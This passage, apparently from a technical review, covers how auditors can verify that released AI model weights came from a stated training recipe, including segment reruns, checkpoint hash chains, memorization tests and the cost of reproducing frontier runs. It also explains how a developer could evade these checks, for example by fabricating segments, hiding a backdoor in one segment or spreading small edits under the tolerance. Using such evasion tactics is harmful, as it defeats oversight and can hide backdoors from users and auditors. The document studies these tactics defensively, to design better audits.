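With ten draws, this bound is 35% for a run that is 10% fabricated, 3% for one that is 30% fabricated and 0.1% for one that is half fabricated. Nguyen and colleagues measured pass rates of 31–49%, 2–4% and 0% for the segment check alone. The 49% was for the convolutional network, where 22 of 45 partly fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. The exact probability of missing every fabricated segment is 30% per run, so if the draws were independent, this would happen in 21 or more of 45 runs only about 1% of the time.

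In the other run, mentioned earlier, a partly computed segment passed with an error of 0.58. Skipping 15 of 50 steps would have given an error of 0.30 if the weights had moved in a straight line, or about √(15/50) = 0.55 if each step had moved in an unrelated direction. The measured value is close to the second estimate, which implies that a developer could skip about two-thirds of the steps in every segment and still pass at the loosest tolerance, 0.84.

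To catch a run that is 10% fabricated at least 95% of the time, the verifier needs 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05. The solution is 28.4, so 29 draws are enough. Smaller shares need more draws:

| Share of segments fabricated | Draws for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers don't depend on the length of the run, so longer runs take relatively less compute to check. Twenty-nine segments of 50 steps make up about 35% of the convolutional network's training but only about 4% of the multilayer perceptron's.

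For a fixed amount of computing, testing shorter segments also makes fabrication more likely to be caught. If 10% of a run is fabricated, a verifier who can redo 500 steps and draws ten segments of 50 steps would miss the fabrication up to 35% of the time. Drawing 50 segments of ten steps would reduce this to about 0.5%, but the developer would have to store five times as many checkpoints.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides training into smaller blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The system is designed for cloud companies that fine-tune a model for a client but keep its weights secret. The client selects blocks, and a secure area of the company's processor redoes them. In an example where 100 of 1,000 blocks are altered, checking ten blocks finds at least one altered block about 65% of the time, as the same formula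 predicts.

When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, the system stored 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples and slowed training by 11% to 28%.

#### A single altered segment

The verifier is much less likely to catch a developer who has altered only one segment. It must draw that segment to catch the alteration, and if it draws *k* segments, the chance of this is *k* divided by the total number of segments. With ten draws, the chance was between 1.5% and 12% for the models of Nguyen and colleagues. To raise it to 95%, the verifier would have to redo 95% of the training.

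Random draws therefore work well against a developer who skips training to save money, because small savings are hardly worth the risk. They offer little protection against one who plants a backdoor in a single segment. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that an attacker's best strategy against random sampling is to concentrate the changes in as few blocks as possible. They argue that the risk of permanently losing a client's trust would still deter many companies.

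#### Keeping the draws secret

The formula holds only if the developer commits to the whole run before learning any of the draws. *SciCheck* relaxes this condition to save storage. The developer commits to one epoch at a time, learns which segments of that epoch the verifier will check, and deletes the rest, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a developer who has seen all *k* draws knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. With ten draws from 83 segments, about 8% of the run comes after the last draw on average, and the developer could fabricate it without risk.

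They suggest drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that past draws give no information about future ones. The number of checks then varies from run to run. They tested neither version in their experiments, because they made all the draws at the start and did not implement the public commitments.

### Linking the segments to the released weights

A developer could pass every segment check with records of honest training and then release a different model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that *SciCheck*, as they describe it, would not prevent this. To prevent it, each segment must start from exactly the weights where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the released weights. Checking this requires no training, only comparing hashes for an exact match.

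*OVIG* includes such a chain. The developer commits to one ordered list of checkpoints, and neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, so no gaps can exist between them. The verifier also checks that the list starts with the agreed initial weights and ends with the delivered model. If the training was supposed to change only some of the weights, the rest must exactly match the initial model.

Jia and colleagues point out that someone could take a stolen model, train it for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as a lucky random start. If the starting weights came from earlier training, they therefore require evidence for that training too, and so on back to a random initialization. Each additional stage is another chance to falsely reject an honest developer. A developer who passes each of three stages 95% of the time would pass all three only 86% of the time.

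An unbroken chain makes edits after training easy to detect. A verifier who compares a release with full reruns would miss any edit smaller than about 12% of the distance between unrelated models, according to the earlier estimate for ResNet-20. With a chain, changing even one bit of the released file makes its hash differ from that of the last checkpoint. An honest developer who averages several checkpoints or quantizes the model before release would also fail this check, so the recipe has to list these operations and the verifier has to repeat them.

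A dishonest developer can respond by moving the edit inside the chain and recording the altered weights as the end of an ordinary segment. The verifier can always redo the last segment, but the developer can choose a different one. Because only one segment is altered, random draws will probably miss it, and a verifier who does draw it will detect the edit only if it exceeds the tolerance.

### Small deviations in every segment

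The developer can also spread an edit over the whole run, keeping each part within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the run has 400 segments. In every segment, the developer pushes the weights in the same chosen direction by 5% of the distance they would normally move. If the normal movements are in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total distance grows only with the square root of the number of segments, to 20 times the movement in one segment. The pushes don't cancel, so they also add up to 400 × 0.05 = 20 times that movement. By this rough calculation, the deviation ends up as large as the total normal movement, although every segment passes. The calculation ignores the tendency of training to undo harmful changes, which might limit a real attack.

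*OVIG* is partly a response to this problem. The verifier reruns a segment of training, then computes the gradient on the same batch at the developer's ending weights and at its own. *OVIG* uses gradients because training often clips or rescales updates, which can hide a deviation in the weights. The test compares the two gradients entry by entry and checks the differences at many percentiles, because a single distance can hide a large change to a few entries.

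They also designed an attack in which the attacker knows the limits and makes the largest change that stays within them, to alter particular predictions. It never succeeded against *OVIG*, even with 2,000-step segments. The same kind of attack sometimes defeated the weight-distance check of Jia and colleagues, even with single-step segments.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers tested their own system with their own attack and did not consider attacks on the optimizer state. If the result holds for other attacks, segment checking would need much less storage. For one language model, increasing the segment length from one step to 2,000 reduced the stored records almost 2,000-fold.

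### Cheaper tests on every segment

Redoing training takes a lot of computation, so a verifier can usually redo only a few segments. Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need little enough computation to run on every segment. The developer gives the verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier looks for signs that each checkpoint came from training on the data listed for the segment before it.

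Their tests rely on the fact that language models temporarily memorize what they have just been trained on. For a training example *d* and a model with weights *W*, they define memorization as:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out data − loss on *d*

Memorization of a text *d* is high when the model predicts *d* better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorization of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then gradually declined. The pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training.

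The verifier can use this pattern to test whether the developer listed the right data for a segment. It measures how much memorization of each example rose during the segment, then counts the listed examples whose rise was above the median for the whole dataset. If the list were no better than a random selection, about half would be above the median. The probability that at least 60 out of 100 randomly selected examples would be above it is 2.8%. Here the null hypothesis is that the developer's list is no better than random, so a segment passes only if there is positive evidence for the developer's claim.

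A related test estimates the largest share of the listed data that the developer could have skipped. Skipped examples should look like held-out data, so about 10% of them should fall in the lowest tenth of the held-out scores. If 4% of all listed examples fall there, the developer skipped at most about 40% of them. In the GPT-2 experiments, the test consistently distinguished segments trained on all the listed data from segments missing even a small share of it. But because the test gives only an upper limit, the verifier still has to redo a suspicious segment to confirm that data are missing.

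Both tests work with 1% of the training examples. The verifier needs about four loss calculations for each sampled example, and each takes about a third as much compute as a training step on that example. The total is 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training. Redoing suspicious segments takes additional compute.

The tests also detect when a developer joins two training runs to hide what happened in the first part of the second run. The weights jump at the join, and the model after the join shows no memorization of the data from before the join. A developer can disguise the jump by inserting checkpoints that gradually blend one model into the other, but the blended models don't show the normal memorization of their supposed training data.

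Choi and colleagues also try to stop developers from inventing batches whose gradients lead to a chosen set of weights. Under their rule, the seed must come from a hash of the dataset, and it sets the order of the data as well as the initial weights. Changing a single bit of the dataset changes the entire order, so the developer has to choose every example before knowing what the weights will be when the model reaches it. The rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training starts.

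Extra data are harder to detect than missing data, because the verifier can't measure memorization of examples the developer never disclosed. The verifier can only check whether the weights move further than expected. The extra movement was detectable when the researchers secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more of a different kind (computer code). Smaller additions to a few segments would go undetected, as would small direct changes to the weights. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use either to insert a backdoor.

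## The cost of a null distribution at frontier scale, and cheaper substitutes

Redoing a few segments of training takes little compute, but it requires checkpoints and batch lists that the developer may not have kept. Without them, the verifier has to repeat whole training runs. The number of runs depends on the error rate the verifier wants, not on the size of the model. The verifier needs 19 reproductions for an average false-reject rate of 5%, and 59 for 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. A null distribution therefore costs 19 or 59 times as much as training the model once.

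A null distribution is affordable for small models. Sellam and colleagues estimate that each of their BERT runs took about 1,728 TPU-hours, or 43,200 for all 25. Testing added around 208 GPU-hours per run, mostly because BERT needs fine-tuning for each benchmark task. Donaghy and colleagues' open model from 2026 has 1.6 billion parameters, and training it with ordinary PyTorch would take about 4,700 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, one run would cost about $9,400, 19 runs about $180,000 and 59 runs about $550,000.

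### The price for a frontier model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s and cost $490 million. Both figures are very uncertain because they rely on vague public statements by xAI and on assumptions about how much it scaled up training after Grok 3.

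Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that shows how the cost depends on its inputs:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The table applies these ranges to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

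| Assumptions | GPU-hours per run | One run | 19 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate, about $2 an hour | 246 million | $0.49 billion | $9.3 billion | $29 billion |
| 35% utilisation, $1.50 an hour | 401 million | $0.60 billion | $11 billion | $36 billion |
| 25% utilisation, $2 an hour | 562 million | $1.1 billion | $21 billion | $66 billion |
| 15% utilisation, $3 an hour | 936 million | $2.8 billion | $53 billion | $166 billion |

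Epoch AI's estimate is the lowest because its GPU-hours imply a utilisation of about 57%, well above Denain and Wu's range. That range may be too low for Grok 4, because it is for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. The calculations below use Epoch AI's estimate, and the true costs could be several times higher.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% increase in H100 rental prices, which would raise the cost of 19 runs from $9.3 billion to about $13 billion. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives list prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. At the highest of these prices, 19 runs would cost $33 billion, although a customer renting hundreds of millions of hours could probably negotiate a discount.

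These sums are large even for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is about what 19 reruns of Grok 4 would cost.

The number of available chips is another limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had computing capacity equal to 615,000 H100s in December 2025. Rerunning Grok 4 19 times on all of that capacity would have taken about ten months, and 59 reruns would have taken about 2.7 years. OpenAI's capacity, equal to 1.74 million H100s, could have completed 19 reruns in just under four months.

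A null distribution will cost even more if training runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At constant prices, 19 reruns of a training run that used five times as much compute as Grok 4's would cost about $47 billion.

### Cheaper sources of the null distribution

A verifier can save most of this money by making an extra assumption. The table shows approximate costs for a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4.

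| Substitute for 19 full reruns | Cost | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the developer already has | Almost nothing | The runs followed the recipe, and the developer has disclosed all of them |
| 19 small models at each of three sizes, plus one full rerun | $0.6 billion | The spread changes predictably with model size |
| One null distribution for ten similar models, plus one full rerun of each | $1.4 billion per model | All ten recipes vary equally between runs |
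| 19 reruns of the last 1% of training | $0.09 billion | The checkpoint at 99% came from the recipe |
| Deterministic training and one full rerun | $0.7 billion | The verifier can duplicate the computing environment |

#### Runs the developer already has

Developers train many models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and other research.

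Most of those experiments probably used different settings or smaller models, so they don't show how much the final recipe varies. The budget would not have covered a full null distribution either. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year, of which about $500 million went to final runs. Spending all the rest on repeating those runs would have produced nine reproductions of each, enough for a false-reject rate of 10%.

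#### Small models and shared null distributions

The verifier could instead measure the spread on small models and extrapolate to the full size. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model one tenth the size needs about one hundredth of the compute. Training 19 models at each of three sizes, roughly 1/10, 1/32 and 1/100 of the full model, would then take about 21% of the compute for one full run.

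The extrapolation is imprecise even if the true standard deviation follows an exact power law in model size. A standard deviation estimated from 19 normally distributed runs is typically off by about 17%, and extending the fitted line to the full size multiplies that error by about 2.2. The 95% interval for the full-size standard deviation therefore runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

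The verifier also can't learn from the small models what score an honest full-size model should get, and needs at least one full rerun to estimate it. The difference between two honest runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. Even if the verifier knows the spread exactly, an alteration that shifts the score by two single-run standard deviations passes 59% of the time at a 5% false-reject rate, compared with 36% if the verifier also knows the average honest score. If the true spread is twice the estimate, the false-reject rate rises to 21%, and if it is half the estimate, the same alteration passes 97% of the time.

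The spread may not follow a power law, because a large model can have loss spikes or learn skills that no small model learns. A ladder of small models is therefore more useful for planning a test than for rejecting a release.

Sharing one null distribution among similar models has the same weakness, because the amount of variation between runs depends on the training recipe. Suppose ten developers split the cost of 19 reruns of a single model and used its spread to test all ten releases. A developer with an unusually noisy recipe would face too many false rejects, and one with an unusually stable recipe could hide larger alterations.

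#### Rerunning the last phase of training

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, repeat only the end of training to test whether a text of unknown origin came from a particular developer's model. They start from a late checkpoint and finish training several times, reshuffling the remaining data each time. If the original model gives the text a much higher probability than the retrained copies do, the text probably came from the original. The comparison is fair if the developer shuffled the data at random, because an unrelated text is then equally likely to get its highest probability from any of the models.

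For models with 3 million parameters, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to produce *p*-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. The tests on larger models used checkpoints that Ai2 had already published. OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B each have three checkpoints trained on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the pretraining data. With 640 tokens of text, the median *p*-value was 0.006 for the 1B model and 0.001 for the 7B model.

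Those two medians overstate the evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues call them approximate because the calculation treats the statistic as normally distributed, and they note that the values are volatile with only two retrained copies. If the *p*-values are one-sided, replacing the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from two copies, raises the medians to about 0.15 and 0.12. The rank rule, which makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, can't give a *p*-value below 1/3 with two copies.

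A verifier could test released weights by comparing them with the retrained copies, using any of the usual statistics. Repeating the last 1% of a run like Grok 4's would cost about $4.9 million per copy, or $93 million for 19. For OLMo 2 7B, training on 50 billion tokens would take about 1,700 GPU-hours per copy, assuming six operations per weight for each token and 35% utilisation. Nineteen copies would cost about $64,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

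The copies share 99% of their training, so they should differ much less than full reruns, and the test should be better at detecting edits made near the end. But if the developer trained on a hidden dataset before the late checkpoint, both the release and the copies would inherit its effects, and the test would not reveal them. A verifier would have to check the earlier training another way, such as by rerunning random segments.

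#### Deterministic training

If the developer trains deterministically, an honest rerun matches the release exactly, so the verifier needs no null distribution. If the deterministic routines reduced training speed by 20%, about the loss reported for matrix multiplication on one type of GPU, the original run would cost about $120 million more and one rerun would cost about $610 million.

Exact repetition across different types of hardware is much slower, but could still be cheaper than measuring a null distribution. Donaghy and colleagues achieved it with a 6.7-fold slowdown. With the same slowdown, a run like Grok 4's would cost an extra $2.8 billion and one rerun would cost $3.3 billion. The total of $6.1 billion is less than the $9.3 billion for 19 ordinary reruns, and the test would detect a change to a single bit. However, their run used about 130,000 times less compute than Grok 4's,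 so the slowdown could be very different at frontier scale.

For future models, determinism therefore looks like the best of these options when the verifier can get matching hardware.

### Null distributions that need no retraining

Some tests have a null distribution that takes almost no compute to sample, because it comes from a random choice that a computer can redraw without training a model. These tests can give exact *p*-values, but they don't test whether the weights came from the recipe.

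#### Independent initial weights

The null hypothesis in the shuffling test of Zhu and colleagues is that two models started from independent random weights. The test needs no retraining because shuffling the hidden units before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards:

π(*A*(*θ*₀)) = *A*(π(*θ*₀))

Here *θ*₀ is the initial weights, *A* is the training procedure and π is a shuffle. The equation fails if different hidden units have different learning rates, or if training uses a fixed pattern of dropout. Only one of the two models has to satisfy it, so a developer can compare its own model with someone else's without trusting their account of how it was trained.

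To get very small *p*-values without making a huge number of shuffled copies, the researchers match the two models' hidden units one-to-one so that the paired units are as similar as possible. If the models are independent, the pairing is random. If one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, most units pair with the unit in the same position. The correlation between the pairing and the original order has a known distribution under the null hypothesis, so a formula gives the *p*-value. The method still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after fine-tuning on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

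A dishonest developer could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units of a copied model. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another version for models whose hidden units multiply two separately computed values. It pairs the units of the two models once by each value and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling moves both values together, so it doesn't hide the relationship. This version's *p*-values are not provably exact, but they behaved correctly on 141 pairs of independent models.

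Neither version can distinguish an honest reproduction from a model trained on different data. Zhu and colleagues count two models with different random seeds as independent even if both were trained on the same data. Llama 2 7B and the original Llama 7B gave *p*-values of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.25 on three statistics. An honest rerun of Llama 2 with a new seed should give similarly nonsignificant values.

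The method could still check one part of a recipe. If the developer discloses the seed, the verifier can regenerate the initial weights and test whether the released model is independent of them. A very small *p*-value would be evidence that training started from those weights. It would not show what data the developer used, and a model edited after training would also give a small *p*-value.

#### The order of the training data

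Another test, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, comes closer to checking the recipe. Like the tests of Choi and colleagues, it relies on the tendency of models to gradually forget training examples, so a model should give slightly higher probabilities to examples it was trained on later. The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the order in which a particular training run used its data.

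The statistic is the rank correlation *r* between each example's position in training and the probability the model gives it. If the order was random and has nothing to do with the model, then for *n* examples:

*t* = *r* × √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*²))

follows Student's *t* distribution to a good approximation. The correlations were small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a model can provide a great many examples. With a million of them, a correlation of 0.01 gives *t* = 10, which has a probability of less than 10⁻²² under the null hypothesis.

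This test seems to have exposed a mistake in a real release, without requiring the model to be retrained. The documentation for one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters lists its training data as a dataset with duplicates removed, but the results strongly suggest (*p* = 10⁻⁶⁰) that it was trained on the version with duplicates.

A small *p*-value here supports the developer's account, but it doesn't rule out later changes. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the *p*-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. A release with a backdoor added by fine-tuning would probably also pass.

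The developer must also commit to the data order before training. Otherwise, it could take any model, sort the claimed training examples by the probability the model gives them, and publish the result as the training order. Deriving the order from a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose, would prevent this.

#### Outputs of known weights

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) tests whether an online service is really running a published model. Its null hypothesis is that the service's outputs have the same distribution as outputs from the published weights.

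They collect several completions of each prompt from both sources and count how often two completions have the same token in the same position. Let *a* be the average agreement between two completions from the published weights, *b* the average between two from the service, and *c* the average between one from each. The statistic is:

*a* + *b* − 2*c*

The test statistic is zero on average if the two distributions are the same. To estimate its null distribution, the researchers draw both sets of completions from the published weights, compute the statistic, and repeat this 1,000 times.

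With an average of ten completions for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of several models, but its power varied widely. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, power was only 7% against an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the 5% false-reject rate. The researchers checked 31 commercial services running Llama models in 2024, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 gave different output distributions from Meta's weights.

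The null distribution takes little compute to estimate because the only randomness comes from generating text with fixed weights. The test treats the released weights as the standard, so it can't show how the developer produced them. If a reproduction were the standard instead, the test would reject every honest release given enough samples, because honest runs with different seeds give different probabilities.

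#### The missing null in membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why a verifier can't estimate a false-reject rate by testing a single model on many different inputs. Membership inference tries to tell whether a model's training data included a particular text, usually by checking whether the model's loss on the text is unusually low. A false positive here means wrongly accusing a developer of using the text.

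The false-positive rate is the probability that a model trained without the text would have as low a loss on it. Measuring this directly means repeating training without the text. Many researchers instead take the one trained model and count how many texts outside its training data have a similarly low loss. This measures how loss varies between texts, but the false-positive rate depends on how it varies between training runs.

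Zhang and colleagues give an example in which models trained without a text *x* have a loss on *x* of 0 half the time and 1 half the time, but always have a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. Accusing the developer of training on *x* whenever the loss on *x* is below 0.5 would be wrong for half of these models, but the false-positive rate estimated from other texts would be zero.

The other texts may also differ systematically from the one in question. Researchers often use texts written after the model's training data ended, and these may have a higher loss just because they mention newer events.

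For large commercial models, Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can establish the false-positive rate, because outsiders don't know the full training set and could not afford to retrain the model even if they did. The same reasoning applies to checking a recipe, since scoring one released model on thousands of questions, or at hundreds of checkpoints, does not show how much a second honest run would differ from it. A verifier has no basis for claiming a 5% false-reject rate without a valid sample of honest runs or a justified model of their variation.

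The researchers propose randomising part of the data before training. For example, a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later rank the model's loss on that number against its loss on every other nine-digit number. If the model never trained on the number, the number has at most a *k* in a billion chance of ranking among the *k* with the lowest loss. The publisher's random choice provides the null distribution, so no retraining is necessary.

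An auditor could similarly ask a developer to include random strings in the training data. A low rank for these strings would show that the model had trained on them, but not that it had trained on the rest of the stated data or that it had trained on no other data.

### Who should supply the reproductions

Training full reproductions is the most direct way to measure the null distribution. The developer can do this most easily because it already has the data, code and hardware, but it also has a strong interest in passing the test.

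A dishonest developer could train the release and every reproduction on the same hidden dataset. All the runs would then be exchangeable, and the test would reject the release no more often than it would reject an honest release.

A developer could also widen the null distribution by choosing which honest runs to report. Suppose it trains 100 reproductions and reports 19, including the most extreme. If the tolerance is the largest reported value and the statistic is normal, an alteration that shifts the statistic by two standard deviations passes about 68% of the time, compared with about 44% if the developer had trained only 19 and reported them all. At frontier scale, 100 full reruns would cost $49 billion, but 100 reruns of the last 1% of training would cost only as much as one full run.

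The verifier can reduce both risks without training every reproduction itself. It can choose the seeds after the developer has committed to the release. It can also require the developer to register every run before starting it and account for any that fail. The verifier can then redo random segments of the reproductions with the disclosed data, which should expose a hidden dataset that affects much of the training. This works even if the developer kept no checkpoints from the original run, because the developer can save checkpoints during the reproductions.

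An outside organisation could run the reproductions instead, but it would need all the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that developers may be reluctant to disclose data because of copyright or competition, so the outside organisation might have to work inside the developer's systems under a confidentiality agreement. Unlike a full reproduction, the test Kuditipudi and colleagues propose can use part of the data, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

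Finding independent hardware is also difficult. The other leading developers have enough chips, but they are competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. A verifier could rent similar machines from these cloud companies, but they depend on the developers as customers and should not control the test.

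It seems reasonable for developers of commercial frontier models to pay for verification, since they benefit from passing. They also choose the training recipe, so having to pay would encourage them to make training deterministic or keep the records needed for segment checks. The verifier should receive the same fee whatever the result, and should control the seeds, the number of runs and the rule for excluding failed runs.

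Reproducing a small open model 19 times costs 19 times as much as the original training. Even if that bill is modest, it could discourage publication. A public funder or the organisations that plan to use the model would be better placed to pay.
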